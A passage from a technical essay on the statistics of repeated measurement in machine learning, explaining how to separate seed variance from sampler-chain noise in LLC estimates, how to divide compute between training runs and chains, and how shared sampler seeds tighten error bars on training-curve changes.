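The estimate of the chain noise is much more precise because it has 15 degrees of freedom. The 95% interval for its standard deviation is 3.0 to 6.2. A study with this design can therefore estimate its measurement noise fairly well but provides very little information about how much its networks differ.

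Even 30 runs can leave the seed variance uncertain if the measurement is noisy enough. For Reveron-Fonseca's yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task, the interval for the seed variance ran from 0 to 0.082. Repeating the evaluations of the same trained agents changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 agents with a memory. The estimate for final success was more precise. For the agents without a memory, the seed variance was 0.0032 (interval 0.0012 to 0.0053), which is a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points (3.5 to 7.3).

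Those intervals come from resampling the seeds, which works reasonably well with 30 seeds. With five, the bootstrap has too few distinct runs to resample, and the F-based interval is safer if the values are roughly normal. If a few seeds produce very different networks, neither method is reliable.

### Runs with unequal chain noise

Some checkpoints are harder to measure than others. Write $\sigma_{w,s}^2$ for the chain variance of run $s$ and $C_s$ for its number of chains. The run means then have different amounts of noise, and their sample variance has an expected value of

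$$\mathbb{E}[V] = \sigma_s^2 + \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{\sigma_{w,s}^2}{C_s}.$$

Subtracting the mean of the runs' squared standard errors from $V$ therefore gives an unbiased estimate of $\sigma_s^2$. Cai proves the corresponding result for when minibatch noise differs between visited points.

Pooling the chain variances first can give a badly wrong estimate when the numbers of chains differ. Suppose four runs have a chain variance of 16 and four chains each, while the fifth has a chain variance of 96. The researcher gives the noisy run 24 chains, so that its mean is as precise as the others. Every run mean then has a noise variance of 4, and the right estimate is still $12.5 - 4 = 8.5$. The pooled chain variance would be about 69, because the noisy run has most of the chains and so gets most of the weight. Multiplying by the average of $1/C_s$, which is 0.21, gives a correction of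 14.3 and an estimate of −1.8.

The two calculations agree when every run has the same number of chains, but one noisy run still affects the result. If all five runs had four chains, the average chain variance would be 32, the correction would be 32 / 4 = 8, and the estimate would be 4.5. Reliability would also differ between runs, so a single figure for the whole study would not show which scores are unreliable.

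The five chain variances in the table lie between 13.3 and 18, which gives no reason to suspect that the noise differs between runs. But four chains per run provide little evidence either way. A variance computed from four normal values has a relative standard deviation of 82%, so a threefold difference between two runs would not be surprising even if their noise were equal.

Giving precise runs more weight in the grand mean helps when chain noise dominates, but when the seed variance dominates, the best weights are nearly equal. Weighting can also bias the grand mean. If networks with a high LLC are harder to measure precisely, the weighted mean will be too low because they get less weight. The plain average of run means avoids this bias.

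### Restricted maximum likelihood and Bayesian fits

Statistical software usually fits the two-level model by likelihood instead of computing mean squares. Assuming normal errors, it finds the values of $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_w^2$ that make the observed numbers most probable. Ordinary maximum likelihood underestimates the seed variance because it ignores the uncertainty in the estimated grand mean. In the example, it gives 6 instead of 8.5. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) accounts for that uncertainty. When every seed has the same number of chains, REML gives exactly the analysis-of-variance estimate whenever that estimate is positive.

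When the analysis-of-variance estimate is negative, REML gives zero and attributes all the variation to the chains. In the example with an estimate of −3, it would pool the between-run and within-run sums of squares, 16 and 240, and estimate the chain variance as $256/19 = 13.5$. An estimate of exactly zero means that the fit has reached the lowest value a variance can take, so it doesn't show that the networks are identical.

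A Bayesian hierarchical model combines the likelihood with a prior distribution for $\sigma_s$, which describes plausible values before seeing the data. A half-normal prior with a scale of 5 gives values above 10 a probability of about 5%. With this prior, and with $\sigma_w^2$ held at 16 for simplicity, the posterior for $\sigma_s$ has a median of 3.1 and a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 8. A prior with a scale of 20 gives a median of 3.7 and an interval of about 0.7 to 12. The upper limit depends heavily on the prior because five runs contain little information about large values. The lower limit is above zero in both cases only because a continuous prior gives no probability to exactly zero, so it is not evidence that the seeds matter.

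For a single table like this one, the mean squares are enough. REML is more useful when the runs have different numbers of chains, or when the study also varies something else, such as the learning rate. It needs a reasonable number of runs. A confidence interval for the grand mean still needs the multiplier from the t-distribution, but some software uses 1.96 instead.

A Bayesian fit is most worthwhile when there is real prior information, such as an earlier study of the same metric with many seeds. It also helps when a study has many checkpoints or model components, because the model can estimate how their variances are distributed and use that distribution to stabilize each estimate. The same approach can handle unequal chain noise. With five runs and no prior information, it is best to report the results under two or three priors, because the data have not settled a conclusion that changes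 with the prior.

### One chain per run

Suppose the study had run only chain 3 for each network. The five estimates would be 41, 48, 40, 48 and 42, with a mean of 43.8 and a variance of 15.2. That variance estimates the sum $\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_w^2$. It could come entirely from the networks, entirely from the chains, or from both, and no statistical method can determine the split from these five numbers alone.

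The standard error of the mean, $\sqrt{15.2/5} = 1.74$, is still valid because the scatter between runs already includes both sources of variance. The components estimated from the full table predict a standard error of $\sqrt{24.5/5} = 2.2$, but a difference of this size is unremarkable when the standard deviation is based on five values.

A researcher with only one chain per run can still estimate $\sigma_w^2$ from each chain's Monte Carlo standard error or, more safely, by running a second chain for some of the networks.

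When a metric averages over many questions, another shortcut is to estimate the variance separately for each question and then combine the results. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) considers a language model that answers each question with some randomness, independently of the others. In this case, the shortcut uses far more of the data than running the whole test five times and taking the variance of the five scores. In a simulated test of 100 questions and five repeats, the variance of the estimate from the five scores was about 500 times as large. The shortcut doesn't work for training seeds, because retraining changes the answers to many questions together.

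### Variance components in machine learning

*DECoVaC* (Boquet, Delisle and colleagues, 2019) fitted a mixed model to 9,000 training runs. A mixed model combines fixed differences between methods with random effects such as seeds. The runs covered three image classifiers and two optimisers, with ten seeds, fifteen settings for each seed and ten reruns of every combination. The estimated standard deviations in accuracy were 0.6 percentage points for seeds, 4.2 for settings and 2.1 for the remaining variation. The seed effect was small but highly significant because there was so much data.

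But their seed component is not quite $\sigma_s^2$, because their equations give each seed number a single effect shared by all the classifiers. The same number produces unrelated initial weights in networks of different shapes, so there is little reason to expect it to affect them all alike. Most of the variation from retraining one classifier would then end up in the other components. To estimate $\sigma_s^2$ for each method, the model needs a separate effect for every combination of method and seed.

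Hagmann and colleagues later brought reliability coefficients into the analysis of language-processing systems. They trained a text summariser with 30 combinations of regularisation strength, noise type and seed. For one standard score, differences between the summarised texts accounted for 55.8% of the variance, regularisation strength for 15%, and the seed for 0.7%, which they describe as negligible.

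Seed variance is a negligible share of the variance between individual summaries, but it may still matter for the system's average score. Averaging over a large test set removes most of the variation between texts, but not the effect a seed has on all of them. The estimated seed variance of 0.00012 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.1 points on the usual 100-point scale, which is larger than the 0.57-point improvement that Hagmann and colleagues had reproduced when comparing the best runs. An estimate from five seeds is rough, but it shows why papers should report the variance itself as well as its percentage of the total.

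Hagmann and colleagues also quote a common scale on which reliability is poor below 0.5, moderate from 0.5 to 0.75, good from 0.75 to 0.9, and excellent above 0.9. The 0.68 in the LLC example is moderate, but its interval from 0 to 0.96 spans all four grades.

Several recent studies report the quantities needed to separate the two variances but don't do the subtraction. How much the omission matters depends on the size of the noise. *The FID Lottery* scored 25 image generators ten times each and found a standard deviation of 0.438 between the generators' means and 0.137 between repeated scores of one generator. Subtracting $0.137^2/10$ from the variance of the means lowers their standard deviation only from 0.438 to 0.436.

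Subtracting the noise variance makes a large difference in the same paper's control experiment, which trained 24 generators from the same seed so that they differed only through tiny rounding differences in parallel computation. Their mean scores had a standard deviation of 0.047. The paper compares this with the standard deviation of 0.119 between repeated scores, but each mean averages ten scores, so noise alone would produce $0.119/\sqrt{10} = 0.038$. Noise therefore explains nearly two thirds of the variance between the means. Subtracting it leaves a standard deviation of about 0.028, which strengthens the paper's conclusion that rounding matters little.

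*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into simpler features. It compares four variants, with three seeds per variant and nine snapshots per training run. For each of 34 scores, it computes the variance of the variant means, the variance across seeds and the variance across snapshots. According to the paper, the variants' share of the variance resembles a reliability coefficient but is not equivalent to one.

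As described, the variance of the variant means still contains noise. For four equivalent variants, the expected share would be about 0.25 if seeds were the only source of noise, and about 0.03 if independent variation between snapshots were the only source. Two of the benchmark's standard scores have shares of 0.09 and 0.10. Noise alone could produce these values, so they are not evidence that the scores can distinguish the variants.

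Another approach is to reduce the noise before measuring the spread. *Signal and Noise* (2025) averages each run's scores over its last few checkpoints, then takes the standard deviation across runs. Averaging reduces the noise, much as extra chains do, but some of it stays in the result. Neighbouring checkpoints are also similar networks, so averaging ten of them usually reduces the noise less than averaging ten independent measurements would.

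Comparing the two sources also requires a common scale. Lu, Zhu and Li (2026), in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, call the variation between seeds negligible for some of their comparisons because the half-width of the 95% interval from resampling test documents was 1.2 to 1.8 times the standard deviation between seeds. That half-width is about two standard errors, so the standard error from the documents was 0.6 to 0.9 times the standard deviation between seeds, and for a single run the seed would contribute more variance than the documents.

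### Evidence for the LLC

Non-exhaustive searches of the preprint literature found no study that reports both variance components for the LLC. The data probably exist. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes running eight independent chains of 4,000 steps for each LLC estimate and applying the estimator to many training runs. If the individual chain averages were kept, the calculation above would take a few lines of code at each checkpoint.

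*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* plots an LLC curve over 100 seeds, with a band of one standard deviation. Such a band has width $\sqrt{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_w^2/C}$, where $C$ is the number of chains behind each estimate. With 100 seeds, this width is known to within about 15%, but the plot alone can't show how much it would shrink with longer chains or more of them.

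## Dividing compute between seeds and chains

Rough estimates of the two variances are enough to plan the next study. Compute can go toward training more networks or running more chains on existing ones. The best split depends on how noisy the chains are, how much the networks differ, and how much compute each additional network or chain takes.

### The allocation formula

Let $c_s$ be the cost of training one run and $c_c$ the cost of one chain, both in the same unit, such as hours on one processor. A study of $S$ runs with $C$ chains each then costs

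$$B = S\,(c_s + C\,c_c).$$

If the claim is about the average over runs, the goal is to make the variance of the grand mean, $\sigma_s^2/S + \sigma_w^2/(SC)$, as small as the budget allows. Solving the budget equation for $S$ and substituting gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sigma_s^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{C}\right)(c_s + C\,c_c).$$

For a fixed budget, the variance is therefore proportional to the variance of one run's mean times the cost of one run with its chains. Adding chains makes the run's mean more precise but also more expensive. After multiplying out, only the terms $C\,c_c\,\sigma_s^2$ and $c_s\,\sigma_w^2/C$ depend on $C$. Their product is the same for every $C$, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

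$$C^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_s}{c_c}\cdot\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_s^2}}.$$

The optimal number of chains per run, $C^*$, is higher when training takes more compute or the chains are noisier. It grows as the square root of training compute, so quadrupling that compute only doubles $C^*$.

The table for seeds A to E gave $\sigma_s^2 = 8.5$ and $\sigma_w^2 = 16$. If training a run costs 10 units and a chain costs 1, then $C^* = \sqrt{10 \times 16/8.5} = 4.3$. These are some of the ways to spend up to 140 units:

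| Runs | Chains per run | Units spent | Standard error | Typical 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 132 | 1.43 | 3.1 |
| 11 | 2 | 132 | 1.22 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 4 | 140 | 1.12 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 8 | 126 | 1.22 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 20 | 120 | 1.52 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 130 | 140 | 2.94 | none |

The single-run design has the largest standard error, but it would look the most precise in a plot. An error bar computed from its 130 chains would be $\sqrt{16/130} = 0.35$, about an eighth of the true standard error. A reader couldn't detect the problem from the data, because estimating the variation between runs requires at least two runs.

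The budget $B$ affects only the number of runs, because it doesn't appear in the formula for $C^*$. With 280 units, 20 runs with four chains each give a standard error of 0.79, whereas keeping ten runs and using 18 chains each gives 0.97. List, Sadoff and Wagner (2011), in *So you want to run an experiment, now what?*, give the same formula for experiments that assign whole groups of people, such as villages, to a treatment. They advise first working out the number of people per group, then adding as many groups as the budget allows. Moerbeek, van Breukelen and Berger (2000), in *Design Issues for Experiments in Multilevel Populations*, reach the same conclusion for pupils in classes and schools: extra money should be spent on more of the units that the experimenter randomises.

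Substituting $C^*$ back into the variance also gives the smallest budget for a target precision:

$$B = \frac{\left(\sigma_s\sqrt{c_s} + \sigma_w\sqrt{c_c}\right)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(\bar y)}.$$

The numerator is about 175 in the example, so a standard error of 1 takes about 175 units of compute. A standard error of 0.5 takes about 700 units, enough for 50 runs with four chains each.

### How close to the optimum a design has to be

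Using two or eight chains per run instead of four makes little difference. The product of variance and cost is $12.5 \times 14 = 175$ with four chains, $16.5 \times 12 = 198$ with two and $10.5 \times 18 = 189$ with eight. For the same spending, two chains give 13% more variance than four, and eight chains give 8% more. (The differences in the table are larger because the designs with two and eight chains leave part of the budget unspent.)

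The minimum is always this flat. If a study uses $k$ times the optimal number of chains, its variance exceeds the minimum by the fraction

$$p\,(1-p)\left(k + \frac{1}{k} - 2\right),$$

where $p$ is the share of the budget that the best design spends on chains, about 30% in the example. Since $p(1-p)$ is at most 1/4, an error of a factor of two in either direction adds at most 12.5% to the variance, and a factor of three adds at most a third. Headrick and Zumbo (2005), in *On Optimizing Multi-Level Designs*, trace this observation to Brooks's work on two-stage sampling in the 1950s, which found that a wide range of subsample sizes keeps at least 90% of the best precision. In the example, that range is three to eight chains. Moerbeek and colleagues describe a case where the best design measures 46 pupils in each of two classes per school. Measuring ten pupils in each of eight classes costs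 the same and raises the variance only from 0.087 to 0.100.

The number of chains must be a whole number. Designs with $n$ and $n+1$ chains are equally good when $n(n+1) = (C^*)^2$, so Headrick and Zumbo round up from $n$ to $n+1$ only if $(C^*)^2$ exceeds $n(n+1)$. In the example, $(C^*)^2$ is 18.8, which is less than $4 \times 5 = 20$, so four chains is best. By the same rule, a second chain is worthwhile when $(C^*)^2$ exceeds 2, and a third when it exceeds 6. *Efficient Study Design with Multiple Measurement Instruments* (2020) finds almost the same thresholds numerically, 2.02 and 6.01, for a more general design in which only some participants receive the direct measurement.

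The number of runs must also be whole, and in a small study this constraint can matter more than the exact value of $C^*$. With 150 units, ten runs with four chains leave 10 units unused, while ten runs with five chains use all of them and lower the variance from 1.25 to 1.17. Computing the variance for a few neighbouring designs and choosing the one with the lowest takes a minute.

When two designs have similar variances, the one with more runs is usually better. In the table, 11 runs with two chains each have the same standard error as seven runs with eight chains each, but the interval is narrower with 11 runs because the t-distribution's multiplier is smaller. More runs also make it easier to see whether one of them is unusual.

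### Planning with uncertain variances

The formula requires a value for $\sigma_w^2/\sigma_s^2$ before the study has measured it. List and colleagues recommend estimating it from earlier data or a pilot experiment. A pilot like the one in the table for seeds A to E leaves the seed variance very uncertain, but the minimum is flat, so a poor estimate raises the variance only modestly. If the true seed variance were a quarter of the pilot's 8.5, using four chains per run would give 16% more variance than the best choice. If it were four times the pilot's value, the increase would be 6%.

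A small pilot can also give a seed variance estimate of zero, which makes the formula's number of chains infinite. It is then safer to try several plausible seed variances and choose a number of chains that does reasonably well for all of them.

When there is no pilot, Headrick and Zumbo suggest considering values of $\rho$ from 0.05 to 0.50, where $\rho$ is the share of a single measurement's variance that lies between units. If a run takes ten times as much compute as a chain, $C^*$ falls from 13.8 to 3.2 over that range, and using seven chains keeps the variance within about 12% of its minimum throughout. However, the range comes from other fields, and $\rho$ for neural networks can fall well outside it, as in *Projected Distillation*.

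### What training and sampling cost in practice

For the LLC, running one chain at every checkpoint can take more compute than the training run, whereas the example assumed a tenth as much. Hoogland and colleagues trained their two-layer language model in about 6 hours on one A100 graphics processor (GPU). Estimating the LLC at all the checkpoints of that run, with 20 chains per checkpoint, took about 200 GPU-hours. If compute is proportional to the number of chains, one chain at every checkpoint took about 10 GPU-hours.

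The chains took longer than training because they required more steps in total. An SGLD step, like a training step, requires a gradient on one batch, and both used batches of 100 sequences. Training took 50,000 steps and each chain took 200. Most of the analysis used a checkpoint every 100 training steps, or 500 checkpoints. Running one chain per checkpoint takes 100,000 steps, twice as many as training. Running twenty per checkpoint takes 2 million, which would take 240 hours at training speed, close to the reported 200.

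If a study measures $M$ checkpoints per run, $c_c$ is therefore $M$ times the compute for a chain at one checkpoint, and $C^*$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{M}$. The variance components for this model are unknown, but the worked example's variances give a sense of scale. For a claim about only the final checkpoint, training a run takes as much compute as 250 chains, and $C^*$ is about 22. For a curve over 500 checkpoints, $C^*$ is about 1. Twenty chains would be close to the best choice for the final checkpoint but far too many for the whole curve.

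Training and measuring the main run took 206 GPU-hours, which would also have been enough for 12 runs with one chain at every checkpoint. With the example's variances, the standard error of the average LLC at each checkpoint would have been 1.4 for the 12 runs, compared with 3.0 for one run with 20 chains. Using 20 chains still suited the main curve, because Hoogland and colleagues used it to divide one particular network's training into stages, and chain noise is the main obstacle to doing that.

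The additional runs used fewer chains and much less compute for sampling. Each took about 1.5 hours of training and 2 hours of LLC estimation on a TPU, Google's processor for neural networks. If a TPU speeds up sampling by the same factor as training, those 2 hours correspond to about 8 GPU-hours, slightly less than the time needed to run one chain at every checkpoint. At that rate, the compute used for the one heavily sampled run would be enough for about 15 lightly sampled ones.

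Training their regression model took 1 to 5 TPU-hours, while LLC estimation took up to 72 hours on CPUs. The allocation formula requires both costs in the same unit, and money is the obvious choice. If a lab has idle CPUs but must wait for TPUs, extra chains cost almost nothing, so it makes sense to run more of them.

Counting the sequences used in training and in LLC estimation compares their compute independently of hardware. Training the regression model used 128 million sequences. One chain of 5,000 steps with batches of 1,024, repeated at 190 checkpoints, uses 973 million, or 7.6 times as many. If compute is proportional to this count, a second chain per run is worthwhile only when $\sigma_w^2$ is more than about 15 times $\sigma_s^2$. That may well be true of this model, since its LLC curves differ very little between training seeds.

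### Burn-in and the length of chains

Assuming a fixed amount of compute per chain also leaves out the choice between many short chains and a few long ones. Every chain needs its own burn-in. Hoogland and colleagues ran ten chains at each checkpoint of the regression model and kept 40,000 of the 50,000 total steps after discarding 1,000 from each chain as burn-in. With the same total, one chain would leave 49,000 draws, four would leave 46,000, and fifty chains of 1,000 steps would leave none.

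When chains are much longer than their autocorrelation time, the noise variance of a run's mean is inversely proportional to the total number of retained draws. Four long chains would then have 13% less noise variance than the ten shorter ones, and one long chain would have 18% less. Four is usually the better choice, because a single chain reduces the variance only slightly further and leaves no other chains to compare it with. Ten shorter chains make sense if they can run in parallel and the researcher wants the result sooner.

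Once the number of chains is fixed, their burn-in is simply part of the cost of each run, and the allocation formula can determine the number of retained draws instead. Write $b$ for the burn-in steps per chain, $c_1$ for the cost of one step, $\sigma^2$ for the variance of a single draw and $A$ for the autocorrelation time. The best total number of retained draws per run is

$$D^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_s + C\,b\,c_1}{c_1}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2 A}{\sigma_s^2}}.$$

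The sampler from the example with 1,000 quadratic directions has $\sigma^2 = 500$ and $A = 39.5$. If training takes as much compute as 10,000 sampler steps, $\sigma_s^2 = 8.5$, and four chains each discard 100 steps, then $D^*$ is about 4,900, or roughly 1,200 draws per chain.

Shortening the burn-in to save compute is a mistake if the chains haven't settled, because it replaces noise that more runs would average out with a bias that remains however many runs are averaged.

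### Repeating a probe measurement

Probe measurements can have more than two levels of repetition. For a probe with a hidden layer, a researcher can train new networks, draw new fitting samples for each network and refit the probe from new starting weights on each sample. Moerbeek and colleagues show that with three nested levels, each optimal number depends only on the two adjacent levels. The best number of refits per fitting sample is

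$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of a new fitting sample}}{\text{cost of a refit}}\cdot\frac{\text{variance from starting weights}}{\text{variance from fitting samples}}},$$

and the number of fitting samples per network follows from the same formula one level up. If a new fitting sample costs 20 times as much as a refit, because the network has to process new text, and the starting weights contribute a fifth as much variance, the answer is two refits per sample. None of these repeats reduces the error from a test set that all the runs share, so test sequences need their own share of the budget.

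### Runs that already exist

If someone else has trained and published the networks, $c_s$ is close to zero and so is $C^*$. The best design is then to run one chain on each of as many networks as possible. Headrick and Zumbo likewise recommend testing each subject once, with as many subjects as the budget allows, when recruiting a subject costs nothing.

The advice holds only while there are more runs to add. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with 154 checkpoints per run. Other public collections include ten runs of GPT-2, an older language model, with 600 checkpoints each. With the example's variances, one chain on each of ten public runs gives a standard error of 1.57. Using all 140 units on chains for those ten runs lowers it to 0.98, compared with 1.12 when the same 140 units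 must also cover training. With only ten runs, no number of chains could bring it below 0.92.

Training models beyond the public runs can be very expensive. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the original models with one run per size, estimates that 25 seeds would have cost about 10 million dollars in compute. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at models with 410 million weights because they lacked compute.

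Measuring the seed variance on smaller training runs saves compute. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* uses three seeds for autoencoders trained on 300 million tokens but only one for a comparison of architectures trained on 1.5 billion, because repeating those runs would have taken too much compute. The paper argues that the architectures differ enough for a single seed to be broadly sufficient. That is reasonable if the seed variance is about the same or smaller after longer training, but checking this would require more than one seed per architecture.

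### When the average over runs is not the target

If the claim is about one checkpoint, seed variance is irrelevant and all the compute should go to measuring that checkpoint. The 130 chains, a poor choice for a claim about the training procedure, are a good choice here, and 0.35 is the right standard error. But bias soon becomes the larger problem. In the earlier sampler example, a finite step size alone moved the estimate from 500 to 506. Once the standard error is well below the plausible bias, repeating the measurement with a smaller step size is more useful than adding chains with the same settings.

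A study whose goal is to estimate $\sigma_s^2$ itself needs more chains per run. With normal errors and at least a few chains per run, the estimate has a variance of approximately

$$\frac{2}{S-1}\left(\sigma_s^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{C}\right)^2.$$

When estimating the seed variance, the variance of a run's mean is squared, so it helps to reduce the chain noise further. In the example, the best number of chains per run rises from about four to about seven. Eight runs with seven chains each use 136 units of compute and estimate the seed variance of 8.5 with a standard deviation of 5.8. Ten runs with four chains each do almost as well, with a standard deviation of 6.0. Twelve runs with one chain each are tolerable for estimating the average but can't separate the two variances.

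Either way, the estimate from 140 units of compute is poor. Reducing its standard deviation to 20% of the true value would take about 82 runs with seven chains each, which is ten times the compute. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* describes three seeds as the minimum for a variance decomposition and warns that its individual results are imprecise. With three runs, the 95% interval for the standard deviation between run means extends from 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate.

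### A metric with little measurement noise

How much repeated measurement helps depends on the metric as well as on the compute required. *The FID Lottery* scored each of 25 image generators ten times. The variance between repeated scores of one generator was only about a tenth of the variance between generators, so ten scores each would be optimal only if training a generator took about 1,000 times as much compute as scoring it once. The 95% interval for the average was 34.74 ± 0.18. With one score per generator, its half-width would have been about 0.19, so the other 225 scores hardly improved the precision of the average, though they were useful for measuring the noise.

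The same paper also tests a version of the score that tunes the generator's guidance separately for every measurement. Guidance controls how strongly each image follows its category label. Tuning makes measurement noise a larger share of the total, and the paper concludes that repeated scoring matters more in this case. That is true for anyone interpreting a single score. When allocating compute, however, the optimal number of scores per generator falls by about half, because the ratio of measurement noise to seed variance only roughly triples while each tuned score takes about 14 evaluations.

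### Two metrics from the same 60 agents

Reveron-Fonseca shows that two metrics computed from the same runs can need compute divided differently between seeds and chains. The agents had 32 steps to find and pick up a red ball on a small grid, and saw only the part in front of them. Reveron-Fonseca tested all 60 agents on 64 maps they had not seen in training. Thirty agents had a memory and 30 did not, and both groups were trained from the same seeds. The three re-evaluations replayed every saved checkpoint with new random choices of action.

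The agents with a memory succeeded on 84.0% of the test maps and those without on 58.9%, a gap of 25.1 points. The size of the gap varied between seeds, and evaluation noise made up 25% of that variance. The other metric was a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had "acquired" the task, which required a success rate of at least 75% on 32 validation maps at two consecutive checkpoints. For the agents with a memory, 76% of the variance in this verdict was evaluation noise. (No agent without a memory ever acquired the task.)

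The threshold explains much of the difference. By the end of training, the agents with a memory averaged just above 80% on the validation maps. At that level, one evaluation on 32 maps can have a standard deviation of up to 7 points, so many agents could land on either side of 75% by chance. A single unlucky episode changes the final success rate by 1/64, but it can make an agent miss the threshold.

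Reveron-Fonseca then calculated how many seeds a study would need to detect a given gap with 80% probability in a test at the 5% level. The required number is proportional to the variance of one seed's result. If noise makes up a share $q$ of that variance with one evaluation, then averaging $R$ evaluations multiplies the variance, and so the number of seeds, by

$$1 - q\left(1 - \frac{1}{R}\right).$$

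With three evaluations, the factor is 0.83 for final success and 0.49 for the verdict, which matches the published numbers:

| Metric | Gap to detect | Seeds with one evaluation | Seeds with three evaluations | Limit with unlimited evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final success | 5 points | 43 | 36 | about 32 |
| Acquired (yes or no) | 10 points | 93 | 46 | about 22 |

Training one agent of each kind took a reported 11.1 minutes in total, and replaying all their checkpoints three times added about 2 minutes. The replays would cut total time from 17 hours to 10 for the 10-point gap in the verdict, but would leave it at about 8 hours for the 5-point gap in final success.

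Measuring final success takes less compute than a full replay because it needs only the final weights, which account for 64 of the replay's 736 episodes. A few extra evaluations of the final weights are therefore worth the small amount of compute they take, but the study would still need more than 30 seeds. The verdict depends on the whole learning curve, so it requires replaying every checkpoint.

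A metric that needs fewer seeds to detect a gap of a given size is not necessarily better, because the gap between architectures may be smaller on that metric. Nine seeds are enough to detect a 5-point gap in the average height of the validation curve, but the two architectures differed by only 5.8 points on that measure. They differed by 25.1 points on final success, where three seeds are enough to detect a 20-point gap.

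*What Broke & Why* (2026) gives similar calculations for reinforcement learning applied to language models. With a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain 44, and a 2-point gain about 99. The paper warns against replacing the standard deviation between runs with the variation within one evaluation. Extra evaluations of each run can't replace many seeds. If evaluation noise made up a quarter of the variance between run scores, even unlimited evaluations would only reduce the number of seeds needed to detect a 2-point gain from 99 to about 74.

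The seed counts for the two architectures apply only to the 64 test maps that all the agents shared. For a claim about new maps, differences in difficulty between maps add an error that more seeds can't reduce. For the agents without a memory, that error alone gives the average success rate a 95% half-width of about 7.4 points, and reducing it to 5 points would take about 140 maps even with unlimited seeds. The gap between architectures is less sensitive to map difficulty because both were tested on the same maps, but a half-width of 5 points still takes 178 seeds for new maps, compared with 21 for the fixed set. Here, adding maps takes much less compute than adding seeds.

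## Error bars on training curves and on differences

A training curve shows dozens or hundreds of estimates, and most claims about it concern changes, such as the LLC rising, levelling off, or rising sooner under one procedure than under another. The error in a change between two checkpoints depends on how the errors at those checkpoints are related, which the researcher partly controls through the sampler seeds.

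### Resetting the sampler seed at every checkpoint

Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the LLC curve by resetting the sampler seed before estimating the LLC at each checkpoint. Every checkpoint then gets the same sequence of random perturbations and, if the batch size stays the same, the same sequence of minibatches. Varying the seed made the curve noisier, but the difference was barely noticeable except toward the end of training.

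In simulation research this technique is known as common random numbers. Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, call it the simplest and probably the most widely used way to make comparisons by simulation more efficient. Suppose one chain's errors at two checkpoints each have variance $\sigma_w^2$, and let $\rho$ now stand for the correlation between them. The difference between the two estimates has a noise variance of $\sigma_w^2 + \sigma_w^2 - 2\rho\sigma_w^2$. Averaging over $C$ chains with different sampler seeds divides this by $C$:

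$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{difference}) = \frac{2\sigma_w^2(1-\rho)}{C}.$$

With $\sigma_w^2 = 16$ and four chains, the standard error of the difference is 2.83 if the errors are independent and 1.26 if $\rho = 0.8$. Reaching 1.26 with independent errors would take twenty chains per checkpoint.

The quadratic example shows where the correlation comes from. Suppose the loss has steepness $h_1$ at one checkpoint and $h_2$ at the other, along the same directions, and both chains receive the same pushes. For long, settled chains with small steps, the correlation between their average losses is about

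$$\frac{2\sqrt{h_1 h_2}}{h_1 + h_2}.$$

The correlation is 0.94 if the steepness doubles between the checkpoints and 0.57 if it rises tenfold. It is lower if the steep directions have turned, because the same pushes then move the loss differently. Neighbouring checkpoints should therefore share more of their error than distant ones. Similarly, in a simulation of maternal deaths from bleeding after childbirth, *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) found a stronger correlation with the untreated scenario when treatment reached 10% of women than when it reached 90%.

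Using the same seed doesn't guarantee the same noise. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes epidemic simulations in which all events draw from one random number generator. After one extra infection, later events get different numbers than in the baseline, and much of the benefit of sharing a seed is lost. SGLD avoids this problem because it uses the same number of random draws at every step. But a Metropolis sampler can accept a move at one checkpoint and reject it at the next, which sends the two chains along different paths. Glasserman and Yao stress that common random numbers work best when similar systems respond similarly to the same input, and an accept-or-reject rule weakens that property.

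*Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013) repeats textbook advice that the only way to measure the gain is to rerun the simulation without common random numbers. With several chains per checkpoint, that isn't necessary. Take seed A's four chains from the worked example, and suppose the same four sampler seeds gave these estimates at an earlier checkpoint:

| | Chain 1 | Chain 2 | Chain 3 | Chain 4 | Mean |
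|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 41 | 34 | 35 | 34 | 36 |
| Final checkpoint | 45 | 35 | 41 | 39 | 40 |
| Rise | 4 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The four rises have a standard deviation of 2.16, so their mean has a standard error of 1.08 and a 95% interval of 4 ± 3.4. Treating the two rows as independent gives a standard error of 2.68 and an interval of about 4 ± 6.6, which includes zero. Readers can't do the first calculation if a paper publishes only the mean and standard error at each checkpoint, because they can't recover the correlation between checkpoints from those numbers.

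The correlation also matters for the regression model's last stage, where the LLC estimate rose by 3.56. If 4.2 is the standard deviation of a repeated ten-chain estimate, the standard error of the rise is 5.9 when the errors are independent. The rise would exceed two standard errors only if $\rho$ were above 0.91. I would not assume a correlation that high, because the two ends of a stage can be many checkpoints apart.

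### Smoothness and the error of the level

Sharing noise between checkpoints makes a curve smoother without changing the error at each checkpoint, so a smooth curve is not evidence that its values are precise. In the example, the standard error of one point on the curve is $\sqrt{16/4} = 2$ for any value of $\rho$. If $\rho$ were 1, the curve would have no visible noise, but all of it would be too high or too low by the same amount, typically about 2.

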